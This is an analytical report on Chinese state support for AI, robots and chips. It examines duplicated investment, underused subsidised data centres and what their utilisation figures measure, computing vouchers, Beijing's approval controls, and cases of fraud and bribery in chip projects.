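In mid-2023 nobody knew which Chinese developers would succeed. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started that year, and a government that limited the field to a few established companies might have kept them out. But a larger field improves the search for good ideas only if the companies try different things. Leia Wang describes the models that dozens of smaller companies released as nearly identical, which suggests that most of them added very little to that search.

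### How far AI resembles electric cars

Supporters of the Chinese approach often point to electric cars. According to Leia Wang, about 500 electric-car ventures appeared in China between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and easily obtained production licences. After subsidies began to shrink and competition grew in 2020, roughly 400 of them closed. The survivors had such low costs that they did very well abroad. In 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars, selling about 38% more of them than Tesla did.

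BYD had been making cars since 2003, so it was not one of the 500 newcomers. They may have helped BYD by forcing it to cut costs and by giving parts suppliers more customers, but its success doesn't show that China needed 500 of them, or even 100.

AI also differs from cars in what companies earn from success. BYD gets paid for every car it exports, but many leading Chinese AI developers publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run for free. Leia Wang reports that in March 2026 Chinese open models overtook American ones on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with about 41% of downloads. These downloads are evidence of influence, but they bring in no money directly. Developers can charge for running the models on their own servers, and Chinese models also passed American ones in February on OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to many different models. Even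 so, Arcesati notes that many Chinese AI companies are struggling to make a profit.

Another difference is that AI developers compete for advanced chips, which are hard to get in China because of American export controls. Suppliers could replace the steel and batteries used by a car start-up that failed in 2018, but a weak model developer in 2023 was using chips that a stronger one could have had. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, called the rush "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". He had an interest in seeing fewer competitors, but his point about chips is sound.

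A failed AI company also leaves less for others to use than a failed carmaker does. Another carmaker can take over a factory, but a mediocre language model is out of date within months. The AI company's engineers can still take what they learned to another company. Wang Yiming similarly argues that duplication wastes more in new industries generally, because they need more capital and their technology changes faster.

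Humanoid robots are more like cars. They need motors, sensors and factories, and a large group of suppliers could lower costs for everyone. If the 150 manufacturers failed at the same rate as the electric-car ventures, about 30 would survive, which is still plenty. But demand is doubtful. People who buy electric cars would have needed a petrol car otherwise, but few factories or households already have a job that only a humanoid robot can do. The comparison with cars may turn out to be a good one if the robots become useful enough, but low production costs won't save the industry if they don't.

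### Who bears the losses?

Crowding mostly benefits people other than those who pay for it. Suppose a city invests 200 million yuan in a robot maker, which sells below cost for three years and then closes. Factories all over China have bought cheap robots, surviving competitors can hire the engineers, and Beijing can point to higher adoption. The city's taxpayers have lost their investment, and its residents may never have used one of the robots.

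Founders can lose even more relative to what they own, because a redemption clause may make them personally liable for repaying investors. Leia Wang compares the market to a Chinese children's game in which players pass a flower around until a drum stops, and whoever is holding it loses. Early investors can profit by selling to later ones, which increasingly include state funds, so the public bears part of the loss.

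This does not prove that the country as a whole loses. Cheap AI could be worth more to its users than it cost the investors, and Beijing may accept the losses in exchange for an industry that the United States can't cut off. These possible gains explain why a central official might tolerate crowding that a prudent city treasurer would not. But defending the waste requires weighing the benefits against the losses, and its supporters have so far presented only the benefits.

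### The campaign against involution

"Involution" is the Chinese term for competition in which many similar companies cut prices until few of them make a profit. Xi has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the party's Politburo has launched a formal campaign against it. The main measures, according to Leia Wang, are voluntary pledges by industries, draft changes to the Pricing Law to ban sales below cost, and a few mergers arranged by the state. The NDRC has told local governments to avoid duplicate investment and has made new data centres harder to approve.

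She judges that the campaign has produced no meaningful results so far. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses sustained improvement in industrial innovation capacity* (2026) reports that in November Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was still calling for stronger efforts to curb involution.

Price data for the whole economy look more encouraging. China Daily's *Ensuring transition from old to new growth drivers* (2026) reports that the GDP deflator, the broadest measure of prices in the economy, rose by 1% in the first three quarters of 2026. We would expect it to fall if companies were still cutting prices everywhere. But the deflator covers everything from food to haircuts and could rise because of energy costs or stronger demand, so we can learn almost nothing from it about prices for AI models or robots.

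For AI, the campaign also conflicts with the adoption targets. Cheap models and devices are the quickest way to get more people using AI, so a ministry that stopped the price cuts would make the 70% target harder to reach. For much the same reason, many of the industry observers Leia Wang cites doubt that the state will push hard to curb overcapacity.

### The October 2026 threat

The party and the cabinet went further in their October 2026 guidelines. They threatened to hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment, Reuters reported. They also told officials not to chase size, novelty or bubbles, and banned the misuse of policies in the name of "new quality productive forces".

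Beijing showed some concern about this from the start. In the AI Plus document, the State Council asked for better systems to assess state capital invested in AI and supervise the risks, according to Huanqiu. Under the October guidelines, the officials who make the decisions could also face personal consequences.

The same guidelines also give those officials reasons to keep investing. In the full text from Xinhua, the party and the cabinet call for faster use of humanoid robots and AI phones, more money for future industries including embodied AI, and the orderly development of the low-altitude economy. A mayor who wants a robot factory can cite the document to justify it. The threat applies only after a major loss, and many projects will not reach that point until the mayor has left. The clause also gives no figure for "major".

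On 20 October, Ren Zhongbao, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high-tech development, explained how the commission would apply the guidelines. *发展新质生产力坚决避免“一哄而上”* (2026), a report by China National Radio's website, sets out three requirements:

- **Planning:** local governments must show that they have the right conditions for an industry before choosing it. Provincial development and reform commissions must control the specialised plans of cities and counties.
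- **Projects:** central and local authorities must examine projects thoroughly before approving them.
- **Support policies:** local governments must stay within the limits that Beijing has set on involution and on cut-throat competition to attract companies.

The planning requirement is the most promising. Unlike a city's own commission, the provincial commission does not answer to the mayor, so it is freer to reject a copycat plan. But it has less reason to reject one if the province has set a large target for the same industry. Zhejiang, for example, would find it awkward to tell its cities to make fewer AI devices while it is trying to reach 500 billion yuan in revenue.

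Ren's example of an overheated industry was hydrogen, though he could have chosen AI or robots. The NDRC is drawing up a plan to place major hydrogen projects more sensibly. A similar plan for AI or robots would be a much stronger sign that Beijing means to limit crowding in those industries.

### Has anyone been punished?

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public case of an official being punished for blind investment under the October guidelines. This is only weak evidence that the threat is empty, because just eight weeks had passed and party investigations usually take much longer.

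Earlier cases suggest how local officials may respond to AI targets. In June 2026 the party's discipline commission named five officials for what it called distorted views of performance. Xinhua's *Sacrificing environment for economic growth, official draws scrutiny* (2026) links the announcement to a party-wide campaign, planned for February to July, to teach officials that good performance means long-term results, even if they are not immediately visible.

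The case closest to blind investment was that of Long Yong, who led a district of Panzhihua, a city in Sichuan, between 2013 and 2021. Xinhua reports that he chose to develop clusters of companies in vanadium and titanium products and rehabilitation equipment without research or expert advice, and handed out large subsidies. Some production lines shut as soon as they were complete because they did not comply with national policy. He also held dozens of events to attract investors, who signed agreements worth billions of yuan, but less than 7% of the promised investment arrived.

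None of the five cases involved AI, though many officials in charge of AI projects would recognise this behaviour. All five officials had also committed other serious violations, and the commission referred them to prosecutors over suspected crimes, so it is impossible to tell whether bad investments alone would have ended Long's career. An honest official who wasted the same amount might have received a warning or no punishment at all.

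The party does act against some related conduct. *China Names and Shames Local Officials Over Hidden Debt Violations* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the discipline commission and the finance ministry published six cases of officials held accountable for hidden local debt. Hidden debt is easier to punish than blind investment because borrowing off the books breaks a clear rule, while an AI project that later looks foolish may have followed every rule when it was approved.

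The delay weakens the threat further. Long left his district post in 2021, and the commission named him five years later. At that pace, a district leader who approves an unnecessary robot park today and leaves the post in 2028 would not appear in a public notice until about 2033.

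## Why did subsidised data centres stand idle?

Local governments built many AI data centres before finding customers, and often filled them with chips that few companies knew how to use. Many were still underused in 2026, when China's leading AI companies were running short of computing power. Those companies needed large clusters of matching chips, but most of the idle centres were small. The amount of idle capacity is less certain, because widely quoted utilisation rates measure different things.

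### The rush to build

In February 2022 Beijing launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a plan to send data from the rich coastal provinces to be processed in the west, where power is cheaper and the climate cooler. It followed earlier national projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country (Hanso (2025), *More Than Meets the AI*). The government named eight regional hubs, including Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, and ten clusters of data centres within them. Western centres would handle work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis, while eastern centres kept the time-sensitive services (Yuan Ye (2025), *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*).

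Solar power cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. By June 2024, direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan. Provinces outside the plan also built data centres. Shaanxi, for example, built 22 large ones in the hope of becoming a hub.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies and local governments rushed to build AI data centres. Beijing encouraged them in 2023 with MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set targets for each year to 2025. At the height of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024, developers announced over 500 new projects (Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*). Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* attributes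 the count to KZ Consulting and places all the announcements in 2023. By the end of 2024, developers had finished at least 150 of the new centres.

Reports of empty centres appeared while construction continued. In September 2024, *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (Data Center Knowledge, 2024) cited Chinese journalists who blamed overestimated demand and a lack of skills. Local governments began to back out of projects. A Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2025) reported 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

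### What the utilisation rates measure

People in the industry use "utilisation" in at least five senses, according to *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu). A centre can therefore have high utilisation in one sense and low utilisation in another. The term can mean the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of equipment that is switched on, how hard the chips work once they are running, how much of their running time goes into training a model rather than waiting for data or recovering from faults, or how much of the computing power earns money.

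| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% used | State Information Center, 2024 | Ordinary processors in privately held servers, not AI chips |
| Up to 80% unused | Local sources quoted by *MIT Technology Review*, March 2025 | Newly built capacity |
| 34–41% used | A Beijing telecoms industry association, May 2025 | Racks in three western clusters |
| 20–30% used | Four people who spoke to Reuters, July 2025 | Data centres, with no stated definition |
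| About 30% used | Research institute of the server maker Inspur | Average use of computing power in AI centres |
| Under 30% used | A Tencent Cloud executive, 2026 | How busy the chips are, multiplied by how efficiently they run |
| 36.8% used | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for 2025 | Hours of chip time used, as a share of the hours on offer |

The lowest figure is for central processors, the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers, and does not measure AI centres. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) quoted it while reporting a glut of AI centres.

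The 80% figure has changed meaning as it has been repeated. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* gives it as the share of new capacity that was unused. In 2026 the American bank JPMorgan cited an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres might be idle. This is probably the same number, but it now covers old centres as well as new ones, and ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. The 虎嗅 article rightly objects to grouping them together.

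Tencent Cloud's figure exaggerates idleness differently, by counting slow running as idle capacity. *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), another 虎嗅 article, reports that Zhang Jin, the executive, multiplied a centre's rated computing power by 0.6 for how efficiently the chips run and by 0.5 for how fully they are loaded, which gives 30%. The article concludes that 70% of the investment is "spinning idle", but on Zhang's numbers the chips are loaded to about half their capacity, and the rest of the loss comes from running slowly. Some of that loss is normal, since even good clusters use only 40 to 50% of their theoretical power when training a model, according to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025).

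CAICT, a think tank affiliated to MIIT, also produced the most precise utilisation figure, 36.8%. It counted about 3.8 billion hours of AI chip time on offer in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion. The figure can't cover the whole country, although commentators call it the national utilisation rate. If each chip was available all year, 3.8 billion hours corresponds to only about 434,000 chips, whereas Chinese buyers acquired more than 2.7 million in 2024 alone. The figure most likely leaves out many of the clusters that large internet companies run for themselves, which are also the busiest.

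Inspur's 30% figure is harder to judge because those who quote it don't explain how the institute calculated it. But Inspur sells servers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the glut. Although the estimates' methods differ too much for them to confirm one another exactly, all those for AI centres suggest that much of the capacity open to outside customers was unused in 2025.

Sheng and colleagues describe a centre in a western city, planned for roughly a thousand AI chips, that had filled fewer than half its racks. The installed servers were less than 30% used, so customers were using under 15% of the centre's planned capacity. It still cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. With those running costs, a similar centre with 1,000 chips would have to charge about 23 yuan per chip-hour to break even if it sold 15% of its available hours, compared with 3.4 yuan if it sold them all.

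### Debt without customers

Public money made it easy to build data centres without knowing who would pay to use them. Governments and the investment companies they own account for about 35% of investors in local computing centres, according to Sheng and colleagues. In December 2024 the General Office of the State Council let local governments use special-purpose bonds as project capital for computing equipment, and raised the limit on such use from 25% to 30%. Project capital is the owner's own stake, which normally gives the owner a reason to be careful, but this rule allowed the stake to be borrowed.

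Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in such centres in 2024, about ten times as much as in 2023. A project manager at a server company said that investors and local governments expected state bodies to buy the computing power, so they tended to build without considering what the market needed. Property investors with few other places to put their money also invested.

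Officials and AI companies also judged the centres by different standards. According to 虎嗅's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), local governments were assessed on money invested, racks installed and rated computing power, while companies cared about hours of chip time, filled racks and the cost of running a model. A half-empty centre could therefore count as a success for the official who approved it. The article counts 458 tenders for AI computing projects in 2024, some of them in rural counties. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

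Some developers never identified a customer. Sheng and colleagues found revenue forecasts that no signed contracts supported. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Economic Daily, describes local governments discovering after construction that nearby companies needed far less computing power than the governments had planned for. In response, Zhongwei, a hub city in Ningxia, now rewards builders only once they have found clients and installed the equipment, according to Hanso.

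### Small centres with the wrong chips

A centre's size and its brand of chip explain much of the difference between busy and idle ones. 郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, gives these ranges:

| Size of centre | Typical use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | Over 70% of racks filled, but servers only 25–40% used |
| About 1,000 chips, leading projects | 60–85% |
| About 1,000 chips, most state-owned and western projects | 25–45% |
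| Under 500 chips | Price wars, with most centres losing money |

郭 also reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips run at close to full load, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle. Companies are used to Nvidia's software, CUDA, and moving a model to another system takes months of engineers' time and may not work well. Export controls left many local governments unable to buy Nvidia's best chips, so they bought Chinese ones that had little supporting software. A centre could therefore have thousands of chips capable of running a model but no customer willing to adapt one for them.

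Skilled staff can solve part of this problem. Economic Daily describes a centre whose team did not understand the chips' software. Use stayed low until the manufacturer sent engineers to work on site, then rose above 80%. CAICT reports similar rates at a few public centres, including one in Ningbo where use has been above 80% since it opened in January 2023. CAICT chose these as good examples, so they are not typical, but they show that a centre owned by local government can be well used.

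### Too far from users?

According to 郭's figures, western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing power but only about 11% of the demand. The east has 55.9% of the computing power and 74% of the demand. This mismatch would hardly matter if eastern companies could easily use western centres.

The main obstacle people mention is latency, the delay while data travels to a data centre and back. Beijing wanted it below 20 milliseconds. CAICT says connections between the hubs largely meet this target, but 郭 puts the delay from some regions to Shanghai at 100 milliseconds. That would rule out self-driving cars and, by CAICT's estimates, online chat and customer service, which need about 50 milliseconds. Data centres with that delay could still make images and videos, for which 200 milliseconds is enough, or train models, which doesn't involve a waiting user.

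Network costs may be just as large a barrier. Renting a one-gigabit-per-second private line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75% of the total cost of a computing task. Data from Qingyang, a hub in Gansu, travels west to Lanzhou before turning back towards the coast. Hanso reports that many western centres ended up storing data instead of processing it, so analysts renamed the plan "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

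Distance can't be the whole explanation, because some remote places are thriving. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has cheap power, is fairly close to Beijing and has attracted several of the largest technology companies. Its operating and planned data centres totalled about 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026. (虎嗅 calls this a tenfold expansion, but compares it with the 1.2 gigawatts already running in 2025, so much of the growth is still only planned.) Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek now train models in Qingyang. Large companies will apparently use western data centres that suit their needs, but not just any centre a local government has already built.

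### From training models to running them

Most of the centres from 2023 and 2024 were meant for training large language models, at a time when every ambitious AI company seemed likely to build its own. Demand for training soon fell. Of 144 companies that registered models with the CAC in 2024, only about 10% were still investing heavily in training when Sixth Tone reported on them. Sixth Tone attributes much of this decline to DeepSeek, whose cheap and freely available models gave other companies little reason to train their own.

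Demand moved from training AI models to inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. According to CAICT, training needs a lot of computing power in one place, while inference depends more on fast memory and quick connections. 郭 estimates that training now accounts for only a quarter of AI computing.

A centre designed for training can usually run models too, but it may be expensive to use for this or too far from users. Many of the small centres were never well suited to training large models, which CAICT says takes clusters of 10,000 chips. It says smaller centres are better at adapting existing models for a particular industry. A town with 1,000 chips might therefore have done better to seek customers such as hospitals or factories than to wait for a new developer of large models like DeepSeek.

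### Why there was a shortage in 2026

Chinese AI models processed about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 and over 140 trillion a day in March 2026. CAICT estimates that demand for AI computing rose by 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply rose by 128% (中国新闻周刊's *37亿大单，到账为0* (2026)). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that almost none of the AI chips in the company's cloud servers were idle. One leading model developer stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to its limit.

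These companies could not simply rent the empty centres. A developer might need 10,000 identical Huawei chips in one building. Ten towns might each have 1,000 chips to spare, but chips from five manufacturers in ten different places would be of little use to that developer, so they could stand idle while it was still short of chips.

New chips were also scarce. Huxiu (虎嗅) estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year on its most advanced lines, while demand for Chinese chips exceeds 4.2 million. Companies therefore looked abroad. Investors have put $49 billion into data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, about a third of it with Chinese backing. Local governments made the shortage worse by buying chips for centres without customers, at least where a busier company could have used them.

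The size of the shortage is as uncertain as that of the glut. 郭 puts it at about 17%, by comparing forecast demand for high-end AI computing in 2026 with total supply in June. But that total includes small and obscure chips that nobody wants, so the gap in high-end computing should be larger. On the other hand, the market for renting computing power grew by only about 60% in the year to the first quarter. That is hard to reconcile with a 417% rise in demand unless rents fell sharply or companies met most of the extra demand with their own chips.

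By June 2026 China had over 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Their total AI computing power was about 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), up from 788 a year earlier. 郭 and Economic Daily still gave 36.8% as the current utilisation rate in October and November, but that figure is CAICT's and describes 2025. If demand has since grown more than twice as fast as supply, some of the idle centres have probably found customers. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for 2026.

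Sixth Tone is more hopeful about the empty centres, comparing them with the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid in the 1990s. Most of those cables went unused after the dot-com crash, but they later made cheap internet services possible. The comparison works better for buildings and power connections than for chips, because cables last for decades, while Sheng and colleagues expect the chips to be out of date within two or three years. The shortage has so far kept the best chips valuable. 郭 reports that some high-end ones still sell for 70% of their original price after five years, though these are the brands that customers already wanted.

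### What vouchers pay for

Computing vouchers subsidise the companies that use computing power instead of those that build centres. In July 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization announced a billion yuan of vouchers in three forms:

| Voucher | Budget | What it refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 600 million yuan | Up to 30% of the rent for AI computing power |
| Model | 300 million yuan | Up to 50% of the cost of using another company's AI model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan |
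| Data | 100 million yuan | Up to 30% of the cost of training data, to a maximum of 5 million yuan |

Young, small companies can reclaim up to 100% of their computing rent for a year. The commission was still subsidising builders too, as it promised to pay up to 10% of the construction cost of centres with Chinese technology.

In its 2026 call for applications, the commission planned four rounds and also called the model voucher a "token voucher", since companies usually pay for models by the token. Applicants must rent from a supplier with which they have no ownership ties, submit an audit and provide computer logs that record each task to the second. The sample form shows a company that rented 128 chips for 90 days and used 88% of the time it paid for. These checks are partly meant to prevent false claims, but they also tie Shanghai's subsidy to use, which the bonds did not do.

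Liaoning, a north-eastern province, introduced a simpler scheme in October 2026, which Yicai reported. It refunds up to 30% of what an organisation spends on computing power, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year, and only if the organisation spends at least 250,000 yuan. At the full rate, three companies would fare like this:

| Yearly spending on computing | Refund | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|
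| 200,000 yuan | None | 0% |
| 1 million yuan | 300,000 yuan | 30% |
| 10 million yuan | 2 million yuan | 20% |

The cap stops the largest companies from taking most of the money. But the minimum excludes the smallest companies, which may be the only ones that need the refund to afford renting at all.

### Who is shut out

Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, is issuing 100 million yuan of computing vouchers, for which universities, companies and some people running one-person businesses can apply. Its Jiang'an district has set aside another 50 million yuan a year for AI, including 10 million for computing vouchers and 10 million for token vouchers. The district has stricter rules for its computing vouchers. Applicants need revenue of at least 5 million yuan in the previous year or a team of at least 20 people, according to *当算力变成消费券* (2026), also on 虎嗅.

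Most AI start-ups with fewer than ten people can't meet either condition. The district is also spending 5 million yuan a year on a community for one-person AI companies, which seem to be excluded by definition from the district's computing vouchers. Officials may have set the threshold to keep out shell companies, but it also keeps out the companies with the least money.

Other places require a minimum level of spending instead. Baoding, a city near Beijing, gives up to 300,000 yuan to companies that buy more than 300,000 yuan of computing power a year. Shanghai's call for applications sets no minimum for revenue, staff or spending, but applicants must operate in Shanghai and pay for an audit, which could use up much of a tiny company's refund.

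### Do vouchers fill idle centres?

Vouchers can help fill a data centre if customers stay away because of its price. They help much less if its chips are unfamiliar or its connections are slow. Jiang'an's vouchers work only on a local platform, which supports common AI software less well than the cloud services that companies already use. Founders told Huxiu (虎嗅) that the cost of moving their work there could cancel out the discount.

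Tying vouchers to local suppliers also splits the market. Liaoning accepts only suppliers registered on the provincial platform with at least 50 petaflops of AI computing power installed. This excludes very small centres and may favour those in the province. Shanghai doesn't require suppliers to be local, and the platform through which companies can apply includes centres in Changsha and in Karamay, in far-western Xinjiang, so its vouchers could help to fill western centres. The Strategist suggests that the overall effect has been the opposite, because generous schemes in rich cities such as Beijing and Shanghai make it more attractive to build in the east.

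The sums are also too small to make much difference nationally. At a 30% refund, Shanghai's 600 million yuan would support 2 billion yuan of rent. CAICT expects Chinese companies to spend more than 260 billion yuan on renting computing power in 2026, so even the country's best-known scheme would cover less than 1% of the market. Much of the subsidy would probably go to companies that would have rented the chips anyway. No published study seems to have compared how much data centres were used before and after a voucher scheme.

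Vouchers can even add to the financial pressure on state-owned centres. The head of one local state company told the magazine *Outlook* that the government wanted cheap computing power to attract businesses, but private operators refused to provide it. The state company provided it instead, but the subsidy went to its customers. The company could cover its running costs but not the depreciation of its chips. The city's voucher budget therefore understates the cost of the policy, because a company the city owns bears part of that cost as losses.

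Economic Daily still prefers subsidising users with vouchers to subsidising builders, because customers will then choose the centres worth keeping. This makes sense if customers can spend the vouchers anywhere, but vouchers that must be spent locally keep the local centre open even if it is bad.

### Beijing's approval controls

The NDRC began a national review of data centres in early 2025. Reuters reported that the commission tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March that year and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the plans said that new projects would have to meet a minimum utilisation rate and have a signed agreement from a buyer of their computing power. The buyer requirement directly addresses the problem of building without customers.

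Beijing has also said data centres should be at least 60% used, and that cities where existing centres are less than 50% used should not build new large ones. How well this works depends on whether officials measure the use of racks or servers. In a 2021 plan, the 60% target referred to racks. If the NDRC still counts racks, a large cluster could meet the target with 70% of its racks full but its servers only 30% used.

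Sheng and colleagues propose a stricter system. A place would get a yellow warning if utilisation fell below 40% and a red one below 30%. Either warning would halt approvals for new centres and reduce the bonds the local government could issue the next year. CAICT's average of 36.8% is already low enough for a yellow warning, so Beijing would have to stop new projects across much of the country during a shortage.

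So far the controls have not stopped local governments from announcing huge projects. As of July 2026, Shatian, a small town in the southern city of Dongguan, was due to get a 100 billion yuan data and computing park by 2030. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, had just opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre (Chen 2026, in *Backlash vs boom*). Both are near large markets, so they may find customers more easily than a centre in Gansu. Some of the nearly 400 centres still planned or under construction may have won approval before the rules changed.

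In November 2025 Beijing began introducing electricity subsidies of up to 50% for data centres that use Chinese chips. The subsidies offset the cost of the extra power these chips use and could let centres charge less, but they also help centres with few customers stay open.

### Joining the centres together

MIIT is working with the three state telecoms companies on a network that would sell spare computing power from centres across the country. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, said in 2025 that the aim was to link public centres nationwide through standard connections by 2028. Users would say how much computing power they needed, without having to care which chips provided it.

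The network is growing quickly. By October 2026 it connected 578 pools of computing power across all 31 mainland provinces, regions and cities, and Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that about 70% of AI computing power was linked to it. But a connected centre is only available for use, and may still be unused.

CAICT has published a few results from local platforms. By July 2025, Shanghai's platform had pooled over 18,000 petaflops of computing power from telecoms companies, cloud providers and centres in other provinces, but CAICT gives no sales figure for it. The platform in the city of Wuxi had combined 20 centres and sold 23.99 million yuan of computing power to 17 companies. That is less than the yearly running cost of the single western centre that Sheng and colleagues describe.

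Engineers have had more success linking distant centres for a single task. China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and kept over 95% of the performance of a single cluster. China Mobile reported over 98% in a similar test. A telecoms company can plan both ends of such a link, whereas the idle centres belong to many owners who bought different chips. 郭 says that combining different brands of chip still sharply reduces efficiency. According to Economic Daily, the owners also lack a trusted way to measure what each has supplied and divide the payment. Even a centre with suitable chips may therefore have little reason to accept work from another province.

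## Where has state money been lost to fraud and corruption?

The best-documented losses are in computer chips, where courts have convicted a prominent company chairman and a senior local official. In AI, journalists and auditors describe ways to cheat but rarely identify a company, a sum or a verdict. Even in chips, bad investments seem to have cost far more than the crimes proved in court.

### What an empty building can mean

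Suppose a city puts 100 million yuan into a company that promises to build an AI data centre, and three years later the building is empty. If the company built it honestly but found no customers, the city made a bad investment. If the company wanted the cheap land that came with the project and met every condition for getting it, it was seeking subsidies within the rules. If it invented customers, or its chairman moved the money into his own firms, that is fraud against the state. If it paid an official to choose it over a better company, that is bribery.

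Fraud and bribery are crimes, unlike failure, but outsiders often can't tell them apart. The people involved also have reasons to obscure what happened. A mayor whose project has collapsed would rather say a swindler caused it than admit the idea was bad, and a swindler would rather blame the market.

Most of the disappointing results of guidance funds can be explained without crime. Wei and colleagues blame weak partners, changes of leadership and the difficulty of judging performance. In 2016, national auditors found a shortage of private capital in the funds, but this was not evidence of theft either.

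### Wuhan Hongxin

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) is the clearest case of fraud against the state, although no verdict against its promoters appears to be public. The promoters set up the company in late 2017 with the backing of a district government in Wuhan. It was supposed to spend 128 billion yuan on a factory that would make China's first 7-nanometre chips, which were then close to the most advanced in the world.

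One promoter of HSMC called himself Cao Shan and posed as a vice-president of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. The business news site KrASIA reports that his real name was Bao Enbao, that he had only finished primary school, and that TSMC had no vice-president called Cao Shan. A phone call to TSMC could have exposed him, but HSMC became a star project for both the city and the province. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, reports that Bao and two partners, none of whom knew anything about chips, exploited local subsidies, building contractors and a respected former TSMC executive.

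The scheme collapsed because of unpaid bills before any inspector stopped it. In November 2019, a court suspended HSMC's right to use its land because of a dispute with an engineering company, and construction stopped the next month. In July 2020, the local government admitted that the project was 112.3 billion yuan short. When TechNode (2020) covered the collapse that September, contractors had not finished any buildings. The district took over the company in November and dismissed its staff in early 2021.

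The state lost much less than the 128 billion yuan often quoted as its loss. If the project was 112.3 billion short, it can have secured only about 15.7 billion, and some of that may have gone on land or equipment that the district could use again. ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* puts the district's own investment in the billions of yuan. That is a terrible result for one district, but a small fraction of 128 billion.

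The central government's checks also limited the damage. HSMC did not qualify for national support because it never completed its land purchases and environmental reports. The district government, which had the most to gain from a famous factory, was the easiest to fool.

HSMC was one of six multibillion-dollar chip projects that failed between 2019 and 2021. Two others, Tacoma Semiconductor and Dehuai Semiconductor, went bankrupt. Without evidence that their founders lied, these two count as bad investments rather than fraud.

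### The managers of the Big Fund

The Big Fund for chips has faced allegations of bribery. In the summer of 2022, the party's discipline commission confirmed investigations of at least six current and former executives of the fund and Sino IC Capital, the company that manages it. Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022) identifies the two most senior as Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, who ran Sino IC Capital from 2014 to 2020.

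Few details of the allegations are public. The commission said it suspected Ding of "serious violations of discipline and laws", which the South China Morning Post explained usually means corruption. It gave more detail about Lu. Cao reports in *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft* that the party expelled him for offences that included buying and decorating company properties for his own enjoyment and accepting improper gifts.

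Fortune (2024) reported that prosecutors charged the former head of Sino IC Capital with bribery in March 2024. Lu and Ding were both still awaiting trial in early 2026, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. More than three years after the investigations began, no court had said how much the alleged bribes were worth or which investments they influenced.

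Bribery at a fund doesn't necessarily mean the fund invested badly. *国家产业投资基金的创新激励效应研究*, a study of listed Chinese chip companies from 2009 to 2021, used difference-in-differences and found that companies became more innovative after the Big Fund invested. The researchers also credit the fund with restraining self-serving behaviour by those companies' managers, although investigators suspect the fund's own managers of such behaviour.

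The study can't show how much was lost to bribery. If Lu took money to favour one good chipmaker over a better one, the chosen company might still grow after the investment, and the loss would be whatever the rejected company could have achieved. Research limited to listed companies would also miss any investment so bad that the company never went public. But the result is evidence against the claim in The China Project's *Mayhem in China’s semiconductor industry as ‘chips madmen’ are arrested* that years of state spending seemed to have produced only failed projects and jailed executives.

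Scandals can also make honest managers timid. Investors cited by China Policy expect the fund to invest more cautiously in its third phase after the crackdown, and to concentrate on materials, equipment and core technologies that China can't easily buy abroad. That might improve its choices, but it could also give managers even more reason to avoid unproven companies.

### Bribes in cheap shares

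A smaller case shows how an official can profit from a favoured industry. Wang Qiaoquan was a senior official in Xuzhou, a city in Jiangsu province, when Jiangsu In-situ Chips, a local maker of chip equipment, began preparing to list on the stock market. According to Caixin (2025), he used a proxy to buy 1% of the company from its chairman for 10 million yuan, when the stake was worth 16.95 million. He then helped the company with its business and its listing.

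The company never listed. If it had, the stake might have been worth several times as much, and he would have looked like a lucky early investor. In December 2023 a court sentenced him to 13 and a half years for bribery. It counted the cheap shares as bribes, along with other gifts including cars and gold bars.

The bribe was a discount of 6.95 million yuan, which cost the chairman rather than the taxpayer. The public's loss depends on what Wang did in return, which could range from speeding up paperwork to directing subsidies to a weak company. The same is true of every bribery case, since an official might take 1 million yuan to approve a grant of 100 million, or to approve one that the company deserved anyway.

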